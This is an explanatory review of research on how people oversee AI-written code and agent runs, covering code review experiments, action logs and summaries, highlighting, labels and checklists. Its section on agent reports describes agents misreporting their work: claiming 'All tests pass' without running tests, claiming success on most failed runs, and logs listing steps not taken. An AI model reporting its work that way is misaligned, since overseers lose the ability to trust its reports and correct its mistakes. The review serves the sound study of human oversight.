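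Braz and colleagues counted the reasons reviewers gave for missing the password in the log. The group without security instructions mentioned focusing on something else nine times, overlooking the code six times and lacking knowledge four times. In the group with the plain security instruction, the counts were one, six and four. The instruction seems to have reduced misses caused by focusing on something else, but not those caused by oversight or lack of knowledge. These are small numbers of self-reports, and the second group had fewer misses to explain.

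*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared security defects that reviewers of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, had caught with others they had missed. Reviewers were best at catching calls to functions known to be dangerous, which they could recognise by name. They were more likely to miss defects that can be found only by running the code or understanding a large part of the program. About 88% of the sampled defects in access control, which determines who may do what, had escaped review. That percentage depends on how the researchers assembled their sample, so the contrast between types of defect is more informative.

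Better attention should help most when the fault is visible on the line and the reviewer already knows the rule it breaks. The password in the log is such a fault for anyone who knows that passwords don't belong there, and the missing equals sign is one for a reviewer who knows the shop's refund policy.

Tests are a better remedy for faults that appear only with particular inputs. A reviewer might see the refund fault by reading the code, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would catch it every time. However, a general request to "check the code" may not produce that test.

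Other faults depend on a rule that the code doesn't contain. A reviewer can't tell from the `<=` in the timetable program whether back-to-back classes should stay separate. They need a specification, a statement of what the program should do, including in awkward cases.

Expertise helps when the reviewer needs to know something that isn't in the code or the specification, such as that attackers can break MD5 quickly. But the expertise has to be relevant. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that more experienced programmers judged assertions better. If the knowledge can be written as a simple rule, such as "never use MD5 for passwords", a security scanner can apply it.

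Some researchers propose that people review AI-written tests and assertions instead of the code, since these are shorter. But participants in the assertion experiment rejected only about half of the incorrect assertions. Running the code against its assertions can catch some of the errors reviewers miss, because a correct function will sometimes fail an incorrect assertion. This doesn't work if the agent based both the code and the assertions on the same misunderstanding of the task. For example, if both treat refunds and cancellations as the same thing, every check will pass, and only someone who knows how refunds should work can tell that both are wrong.

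## Action logs and summaries: what the reviewer is not shown

In the experiments on code and assertions, the faulty line was on the reviewer's screen. But when an agent works on websites or servers, the reviewer may never see the step that went wrong, and then even careful reading can't catch it. The clean copy of an edited contract has the same problem, because it doesn't show the old liability cap.

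### Too long to read, or too short to check

A tool could show every step, but action logs quickly become too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a run in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie furthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read the log and check the answer, which was two city names.

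Designers therefore add summaries. Suppose the tool in the backup example displays only the agent's closing line, "removed backups older than 90 days". The two file counts that reveal the mistake, 140 and 163, are no longer on the screen. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the reviewer's hit rate is now

hit rate = share of faults the display reveals × share of those the reviewer catches

A full log might show every fault but be so tedious that the reviewer catches only 30% of them. A summary that shows half of the faults would then be better if the reviewer caught 80% of those, which is 40% of all the faults. But even a perfect reader of that summary would catch only 50%. To catch more, the reviewer has to look beyond the summary, for instance by opening the full log or checking the backup folder.

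### The aquarium passes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, displays its plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

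The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. If the agent's estimate for one child's day ticket is $5 too low, the saving is wrong by $20 over four visits, and the total looks just as plausible.

Another assumption was harder to notice. Visitors to the aquarium's website have to tick a box to get the price for Washington State residents, and the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers didn't count this assumption as an error unless the participant had asked for something different, so two correct answers out of 12 is a generous score.

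Sometimes the log itself was wrong. One participant added side dishes to a pizza order, and the log listed three items as added, but the basket contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it. They could have found the error by checking the basket, but not by rereading the log.

Not every miss was due to the display. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

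A study of twelve people is enough to show that most users can miss errors like these, but not how common the problem is, particularly since the researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes made mistakes.

### A flowchart, citations or a list of requirements

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to condense the log. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. The second was a short written explanation with links to screenshots, which they called citations. The third listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, for example, the agent might assume that the family won't bring guests.

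Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could always open the full log. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
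| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the list of requirements, but each design had its own three tasks, so the list's tasks may have been easier. People also spent longer with the list and opened the full log more often, which may have helped as much as the list itself.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows that process well, but an agent can visit all the right pages in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price from one of them.

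None of the three designs corrected errors in the agent's own account. The researchers made the summaries by hand from the log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list showed a tick. A reviewer who trusted that tick would have been worse off than one with no list.

### Faster checking, but no more errors caught

The third study tested an interface built around the list. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it had left unresolved, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant part of the log and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

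Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary log and 230 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is 0.67 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign in the table means the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

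| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time taken, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy rose by two judgements, from 35 of 48 with the ordinary log to 37 of 48 with the new interface. Participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary log and none with the new interface, which accounts for the whole gain. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

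The effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, participants were more confident on average when they rightly accepted an answer (5.0) than when they wrongly accepted one (3.6), so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a mistake. The researchers suggest that the green ticks may partly explain this.

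With 12 participants, these results are all tentative. If each person's scores under the two conditions correlate moderately (0.5), a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only when g is about 0.9 or more. Detecting a true effect of 0.18 as reliably would take about 240 people. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, so the study hasn't shown that the interface is useless. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it, with 11 missed errors in each condition. Many participants also looked up the answer themselves in a browser, which could have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

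### What agents leave out of their reports

Many users read only the agent's closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the agents' stated plans and action logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical closing message made four claims. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model given only the message scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 at reconstructing the kinds of action in the log.

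The one-in-eleven figure makes the reports look worse than they are. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a message with four claims could cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%, even if one of those claims was "updated all twelve files". They also used only the last message of each session. Agents sent about seven on average, and the earlier ones may have described earlier work. Some omissions are also reasonable, since reviewers don't want to hear about every file an agent opened.

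Whether the message leaves out the step that went wrong matters more, but the study didn't measure that directly. The closest evidence is that in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, closing messages omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. A short report is therefore normal and is almost no sign of trouble.

In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, agents dropped an average of 28% of the steps they had planned. When an agent kept to its plan, its closing message tended to match what it had done. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions (rank correlation 0.55). The last line of the backup log is an invented example of this. The researchers compared only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so their result doesn't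 show that the messages were false.

Some claims in the agents' closing messages were false or at least unsupported. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run a test. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such step. The study doesn't establish how common this is, because the AI model that checked the claims often disagreed with a human coder. Someone who reads only the closing message can't tell these claims from true ones. The evidence against them is a step missing from the log, which is easy to overlook unless the reader is searching for it.

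*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports firmer numbers for a computer-use agent, which operates ordinary desktop programs through the screen. The agent failed 71 of 361 test tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures (90%). It also claimed success in 267 of its 290 successful runs (92%). A user could therefore learn almost nothing from the claim, since 19.3% of the runs in which the agent claimed success had failed, compared with 19.7% of all runs.

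The log held more evidence. In 59 of the failed runs, the agent wrote remarks such as "Wait, I've been going in circles", but similar remarks appeared in 131 of the successful runs. A reviewer who flagged every run with such a remark would catch 83% of the failed runs and wrongly flag 45% of the successful ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. Flagging every run without a success claim would give a d′ of only about 0.1. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of deliberate deception.

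In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of agent failures. The failures that users rated as more severe were also the ones they thought were harder to notice. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, not measurements of detection. But one of the Reddit posts behind the scenarios describes such a failure, in which an agent reported updating 15 files and had missed one.

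### Right results from the wrong steps

A correct final result can still hide a fault. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. Its figures were within the permitted margin, so the team at first thought it had succeeded.

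When the researchers read the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. If three flies move at 6, 10 and 14 millimetres a second, the average is 10, and an agent that measures only the second fly also gets 10. With different flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer. Nobody could have found this fault from the output file, because its numbers were acceptable.

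The lab's lead researcher described another fault, which hardly shows up on a graph. To label when a fly's leg is on the ground, an agent may pass data between two programming languages, Python and MATLAB. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB numbers it 1. If the agent doesn't adjust for this, every label is off by one video frame, but the graph still looks plausible. A reviewer would have to compare the frame numbers to find the error. These individual cases show how a reviewer can miss a fault on a display, but not how often that happens.

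### Watching the agent work

People can oversee an agent before and during its work, as well as by reading the log afterward. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it as it ran. Watching may show them what a summary leaves out.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on web pages with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. They supervised by watching a recording they could pause, and skipped a task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

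When supervising, people avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of the 16 designs, equally often in four and less often in two. Operator may account for much of this improvement, because it had avoided 11 of the designs on its own in an earlier test. With the other five, it had stopped to ask the user, as a coding agent does with a permission prompt, so those five are a better test of supervision.

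| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

Supervision seems to have helped with most of these, although each percentage comes from only about 11 people. But participants often succeeded without recognising the manipulation, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone.

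Tang and colleagues say this happened because participants' attention narrowed to the agent's path. One participant said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Those products were on the screen, so this resembles inattentional blindness, and a reminder to look around might have helped. Two other participants examined only the browser tab that the agent had opened and missed alternatives in other tabs. A reminder probably would not have helped them, since they presumably could not open those tabs from a recording.

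### Stepping in before or during the work

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user.

Strategy affected how often users faced a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they could correct one once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users did not get correspondingly better at intervening when one occurred. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a decision was needed. No strategy was best on all of the participants' ratings.

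These results suggest that a plan is useful mainly because it lets people settle questions before the agent acts. In the aquarium task, asking where the family lived would have settled the resident price, and the user would not have had to notice an unticked box later. But nobody knew the youth price was missing until the agent reached the website. The user could have caught that only if the agent had stopped to ask or had marked the figure as a guess in its answer.

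## Changes to the display that have been tested

Researchers and tool makers have proposed larger changes to the display than marking a guessed price as a guess. They often report that people liked the changes or finished sooner, but neither result means that people caught more faults. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface for action logs, for example, did not help people catch more wrong answers. Experimenters have to count both hits and false alarms to judge a display, and few have done so.

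### Splitting a mixed change

An agent asked to add a student discount might also rename variables and move functions. The reviewer then has to work out which lines belong to which job. Giving each job its own pull request would leave fewer irrelevant lines around each fault.

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues (2019) tested whether splitting a change into separate pull requests affects how well people review it. The 28 participants, who were software developers and students, all reviewed the same 100 or so lines across seven files of a small arcade game. The lines gave one of the game's enemies a new behavior and moved some code that all the enemies used into one shared place. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received both changes in a single pull request, and the others received a separate pull request for each. The researchers had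 seeded three faults in the code, so the 14 people in each group could make up to 42 catches in total.

| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, of 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Splitting the change did not help people catch more faults. But the groups were small, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 26 percentage points worse to 12 points better. Hardly anyone found the third fault in either version, so the comparison depends mostly on the other two.

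The only statistically significant difference in the table is the fall in false alarms (p = 0.03). It rests on seven comments in total, and the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for multiple testing. Hits fell too, so people could have been using a stricter criterion rather than seeing better. People with the split version did suggest more improvements, which is evidence against a stricter criterion, but that difference could easily be chance.

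Splitting a 100-line change leaves little room for improvement. Baum and colleagues' reviewers caught a much larger share of the faults in a small change than in large ones, so splitting might help more with a 1,000-line pull request from an agent. But it could make faults like the swapped arguments harder to find if the two places the reviewer has to compare end up in different pull requests. Di Biase and colleagues saw that reviewers had to close one pull request before opening the other, and suspected that the switch slowed them down.

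Still, splitting takes a team little effort when an agent does it, so the team could reasonably ask for it just to reduce false alarms, without expecting it to raise the hit rate.

### Putting the riskiest files first

Reviewers catch more defects in the first file than in the last, so Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools could show the most critical files first, though it is difficult to know which files those are.

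In *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction*, Olewicki, Habchi and Adams (2024) used changes that had already been reviewed. They called a file a "hot spot" if the original reviewers had commented on it or the change's author had revised it. They asked 29 experienced developers at one company to review five-file changes that were new to them, some with the hot spots listed first and some with the files in alphabetical order.

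People wrote an average of 2.9 comments per review when the hot spots came first, compared with 2.3 in the other order. Hot spots made up 53% of the files that received comments, up from 40%, and 28% of hot spots received a comment, up from 20%. The median review took 11.4 minutes with either order.

If every hot spot contained a fault, this would be a rise in the hit rate from 20% to 28%. But a file may be a hot spot only because someone once asked for a clearer name in it. In their GitHub data, Rahman and colleagues found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. This doesn't show that the comments were useless, since difficult files may get more comments and also have more bugs, but it makes comment counts a poor substitute for fault counts.

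Reordering files also takes attention away from whichever ends up last. If detection falls evenly from the 57% that Fregnan and colleagues found for the first file to the 40% they found for the last, a fault at a random position has about a 48% chance of being found. A tool that always put the faulty file first would raise this to 57%, but one that put it first half the time and last the other half would not improve it.

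Olewicki and colleagues trained models to predict hot spots. The models' median F1 scores were between 40% and 62% out of 100%. F1 combines the share of hot spots a model finds with the share of its picks that are right. Ordering by these predictions would still have put more hot spots near the top than alphabetical order does.

A simpler rule is to start with the files that changed most. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) applied this rule to review data from IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used programming tool. The rule placed the files that needed more reviewing effort higher than alphabetical order did. The study did not test whether this order helped reviewers catch more faults. The order also has a weakness with AI-made changes, because it would put a file whose only change is the missing equals sign in the refund rule below every file full of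 renamed variables.

Baum and colleagues recommend that tools keep related code close together, ideally on the same screen, and show information before the reader needs it. This might help with faults like the swapped arguments. Their test of this approach was inconclusive, partly because only 50 people finished and they had calculated that they needed at least 60.

In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10% considered alphabetical order the best, and 64% worried that it might make them miss bugs. These opinions are a good reason to test other orders experimentally, but they don't show that another order would help.

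### Diffs that follow the structure of the code

An ordinary diff compares lines of text. Suppose an agent moves a library's rule for late fees to the bottom of its file and changes one character on the way:

```diff
-def late_fee(days_late):
-    if days_late <= 3:
-        return 0
-    return min(days_late * 0.25, 50)
-
 def loan_period(item):
     ...                  (40 unchanged lines)
+
+def late_fee(days_late):
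+    if days_late <= 8:
+        return 0
+    return min(days_late * 0.25, 50)
```

The library used to charge borrowers from the fourth day and now charges them from the ninth. The diff shows the new number of free days, 8, but does nothing to make it stand out.

A structural diff starts by parsing both versions, which means working out what functions, conditions and values they contain and how these fit together. It then pairs each piece of the old code with the most similar piece of the new code, wherever that piece is now. Finally, it shows only the differences within each pair:

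```
late_fee: moved to the end of the file
    if days_late <= 3    →    if days_late <= 8
```

The reviewer now sees only the old number beside the new one. A tool can treat renaming similarly. If `customer` becomes `client` in 200 places, it can show the rename as a single entry, which makes any other edit on those lines visible. Git, the version-tracking program most programmers use, has a simpler option that gives moved lines their own colours, which can make an altered line in a moved block easier to spot.

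In theory, this should do a lot to prevent change blindness. But no published experiment seems to have seeded faults in moved code and counted how many of them reviewers caught with each kind of diff, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A structural diff might also give false reassurance, because moving code can change what it does even if every character stays the same. Suppose a program takes $10 off a $100 order and then adds 20% tax, for a total of $108. If an agent swaps the two steps, the customer pays $110. A structural diff would correctly show that a line had moved and its text had not changed, which a reviewer in a hurry could easily take to mean there was nothing to check. A fair experiment would have to include faults of this kind as well as altered characters.

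### Two ways to highlight doubtful code

A tool can highlight the parts of a change that the reviewer should doubt. A language model writes code one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability, so the simplest method is to highlight the tokens that had a low probability.

A low probability doesn't always mean an error, however. A new variable could sensibly be called `total`, `amount` or `cost`, so none of these names has a high probability. A model can also give a high probability to a wrong token. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared this method with highlighting the tokens that a programmer would probably change.

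Nine programmers first corrected three short AI-written programs, with six people working on each program. The tool then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

One of the programs converted numbers to base 7 but wrongly added a zero to every answer. The predicted-edit method highlighted only that zero, while the probability method highlighted correct words such as `if` and `return`.

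Thirty other programmers then corrected the three programs, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none. They had ten minutes for each program and could run a set of tests.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

People were significantly faster with the predicted edits than with the low-probability highlights, but the speedup over no highlights was of borderline significance (p = 0.07). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Even if the rise from 38% to 50% is real, it may come from speed rather than better detection, since 44% of participants ran out of time with the predicted edits, compared with about 70% in the other two conditions.

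The better highlights, which came from the predicted-edit method, affected what people changed. People edited 65% of the highlighted tokens, but only about 47% of the same tokens without highlighting. Low-probability highlights made almost no difference (26% compared with 23%), so people seem to have ignored them. One participant dismissed them as noise.

The predicted edits were close to an answer key, since other programmers had corrected the same code. A real tool would probably help less, because it would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that a model trained on people's edits learns only about mistakes that people notice. If almost everyone overlooks the `<=` that merges back-to-back classes in a timetable, the tool will leave it unmarked.

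The study is also an imperfect test of review because participants had to repair the code as well as find the errors, and they knew from a failed test that something was wrong. False alarms were not counted separately.

### What happens to the unmarked code

Highlights might make people less careful with code that isn't highlighted. Several participants said they took a lack of highlighting as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Highlights also can't mark a line that the model left out.

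In the base 7 program, deleting the highlighted zero was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case that it had no code to handle. Three of the nine people with predicted-edit highlights handed it in with that fault, as did two of the 11 people with no highlights. These numbers are far too small to show whether the highlights made people careless.

The experiment gives no real sign that people edited unmarked code less when they had predicted-edit highlights. They left 87% of the unmarked tokens alone with these highlights, compared with 79% of all tokens when there were no highlights. The difference looks like evidence of neglect, but the second figure includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked, which people were always more likely to change. Without those tokens, a rough calculation from the paper's averages puts the second figure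 at about 87% too.

The danger is still plausible, and how much it matters depends on how many of the faults the tool marks. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of all faults without highlights. With highlights, they catch 80% of the marked faults but only 35% of the unmarked ones. If s is the share of faults that the tool marks, then

hit rate = 0.80 × s + 0.35 × (1 − s)

The hit rate exceeds 50% only if the tool marks more than a third of the faults. If it marks a fifth, the hit rate falls to 44%, even though every reviewer may feel that the tool is helping.

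*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a newer tool, Spotlight, which uses a language model to pick out the regions of an AI-written diff that most need review and rank them by severity. Its evaluation compares the tool's output with comments in a benchmark. This helps measure which problems the tool marks, but not whether reviewers catch more of those problems or fewer of the unmarked ones. The evaluation also leaves out problems that can't be identified from the diff alone, such as the untouched invoice code that still divides prices by 100.

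### Labels for AI-written code

A label that says an AI system wrote the code is a much vaguer warning than a highlighted token. It might make reviewers more suspicious, or remind them to look for the mistakes AI systems tend to make.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah and colleagues (June 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The researchers could then compare participants who saw a passage with a label with those who saw the same passage without one.

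People looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complicated. On one six-line passage they spent about 5 seconds more, an increase of a third. On a 25-line passage the increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%. For very short and simple passages, the time hardly differed.

Participants' eyes moved in jumps of about the same length whether or not the code had a label mentioning AI. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues take this to mean that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. The extra time might still be useful, for example if people reread a line or thought harder about it. But the labelled code was also highlighted, so the colour may explain some of the extra time.

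The files contained seeded faults, but the researchers did not assess whether participants found them, and told participants in advance that they wouldn't. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra time helped participants find more faults, or whether they spent less time on the unlabelled code as a result.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, did measure performance. (They are not the Tang and Chen who studied manipulative web pages.) They gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs written by GitHub's Copilot, with 12 known bugs. They told a random half of the participants where the code came from. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 never realised that an AI system had written it.

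The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group (p = 0.04), or about seven bugs per person instead of just over five. They also spent 23% more time looking at the screen with a steady gaze, and reported more effort.

This is the best evidence that knowing the source of code helps people deal with its faults, but there are several reasons not to rely on it. The participants all knew they were supposed to check and repair the code, and they could run it. The groups were small, and the paper doesn't report how often people changed code that was already right. The bugs were also typical of an early coding assistant. In one program, a lion had feathers. Such a mistake may be easier to make sense of if you know that an AI system wrote the code, but today's agents make fewer mistakes that strange.

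Labels had no clear effect in Singh and colleagues' much larger experiment. But those participants only had to accept or reject a revision, while Tang and colleagues gave people up to 20 minutes to explore and repair each program. A label may help people who have the time and tools to act on their suspicion, but adding one to an ordinary diff may not help much.

Labels will also lose any value they have as AI systems write more of the code. When an agent has written the whole pull request, every file has a label, so the labels don't help the reviewer decide where to look.

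The prompt in the label may be more useful than the label itself. Fourteen of Khojah and colleagues' participants used it in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against and others to understand what the code was for. A prompt that mentions a thirty-day refund promise would give a reviewer a reason to question `<` in place of `<=`. But the prompt helps only if the person who wrote it thought to include that rule.

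### Adding context to agents' pull requests

Tools can show reviewers more than the prompt, such as the agent's reasons for a change or the complete record of its session. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (October 2026) sets out a plan to test this. Developers will review agents' changes with the diff alone, or with the diff plus either the prompt, a short summary of the reasons, or the full session record. The researchers will count the defects found and the false alarms, check whether people were right to accept or reject each change, and measure review time. If they run the experiment with enough people, they will answer the question that most earlier studies left open.

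There is some evidence that extra material slows reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in real use in October and November 2024. When a reviewer left a comment, an AI system suggested a patch to address it. Reviewers who could see these patches spent 5.5% longer looking at each diff, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's patch as well as the author's code. The team then ran a second trial with the patches collapsed on the reviewer's screen, so that reviewers could open them if they wanted to.

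A 5.5% increase in review time is small and would be worth accepting if the patches helped reviewers notice faults, but the trial measured only time. A faster review doesn't prove that a display is better either, because reviewers can also save time by reading less.

### The designs compared

The percentages for highlighting are shares of tests passed, since that study did not count faults caught.

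| Design | Effect on detection | Effect on time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a mixed change | No gain in faults caught (40%, compared with 48% unsplit); fewer false alarms (1, compared with 6) | No clear change | Weak: one randomised experiment with 28 people and a short change |
| Riskiest files first | Not measured; more comments, and more of them on known hot spots | No change | Weak: 29 developers, with perfect predictions |
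| Related code together | Unclear | Unclear | Inconclusive: 50 people, fewer than planned |
| Structural diff | Unknown | Unknown | Only the likely mechanism |
| Highlighting low-probability tokens | No gain (30%, compared with 38% without highlights) | No gain | Weak: 30 programmers |
| Highlighting predicted edits | Possible gain (50%, compared with 38%), but could be chance | About 7% faster, borderline | Weak: the same 30 programmers, with nearly ideal highlights |
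| Labels on AI-written code | No reliable effect on decisions to accept | Up to 60% longer looking at labelled code | Moderate for decisions (385 developers), weaker for time (32) |
| Telling people beforehand that AI wrote the code | More bugs repaired (58%, compared with 45%); false alarms unknown | 23% more time looking | Weak: 28 people, mostly students |
| Showing reviewers AI-written patches | Not measured | 5.5% longer | Good for time only: a randomised trial in real work |

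## Changes to the reviewer's task that have been tested

A team can also change the reviewer's task without changing the diff. The best evidence for most of these changes comes from studies that used X-ray images and letters on a screen, so how well the changes work for code is partly a guess.

### Checklists and reading strategies

A checklist should help most with inattentional blindness, because it reminds reviewers to look for things the task doesn't bring to mind. It can also supply a rule they don't know. But the security checklists that Braz and colleagues tested had no measurable benefit over simply telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections by professional engineers and found no evidence that checklists improved them.

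Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, also tested firmer guidance. They randomly assigned 67 developers to work with no aid, an ordinary checklist or a "guided" checklist, in which the tool led the developer through the review step by step and adapted the steps to the code. Each developer reviewed three changes.

| | No aid | Checklist | Guided checklist |
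|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, small change | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| Faults found, large change A | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Faults found, large change B | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Faults found, overall | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The overall differences could easily be due to chance. The ordinary checklist's true effect could be anywhere from about 4 percentage points worse than no aid to 10 points better. The guided checklist looks best on the small change, but on that change people using it spent 25 minutes, compared with 14 for people with no aid, and the extra time may explain the gain.

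Almost all the participants found few of the faults. About 72% of them didn't regularly review code, and people who find 7% of the faults may not know enough to act on a checklist's reminders. The mostly professional reviewers in Baum and colleagues' experiment found a far larger share, so a checklist might affect them differently.

Experienced reviewers may not want a fixed procedure. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), a study that observed and interviewed people whom others had recommended as great reviewers, found that they work opportunistically. A set order of steps could get in their way, although watching good reviewers doesn't show which of their habits make them good.

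### Making targets less rare

Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets, raised the detection of rare targets.

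Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment in which people searched 1,000 X-ray pictures of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Ten times along the way, they saw a burst of 40 pictures, half with a target, and received feedback. Their miss rate was then no higher for the rare targets than for the frequent ones. But false alarms rose and sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, so the bursts had mainly made people more willing to report a target. Two later studies, with newly trained airport screeners and with specialists who examine cells for signs of cancer, found some gain in sensitivity as well.

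Bursts of planted targets add a lot of work. Searchers in Wolfe's study had to look at 400 extra pictures, containing 200 planted targets, to improve their detection of 20 real ones. The effect of each burst fades within a few dozen pictures.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker and colleagues tested bursts against single planted targets scattered through the task. The 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T, plus 50 extra displays with feedback. Both methods raised the hit rate by similar amounts. False alarms stayed at about 1% to 2%, so here the students seem to have become more sensitive, not just more willing to say yes.

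Planted targets help only if they resemble the real ones. When people had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that people's eyes went more readily to items that resembled the planted letter, but that they didn't inspect more items overall, which may explain the result. If code works the same way, planting leaked passwords would do little to help a reviewer notice `<` in place of `<=`.

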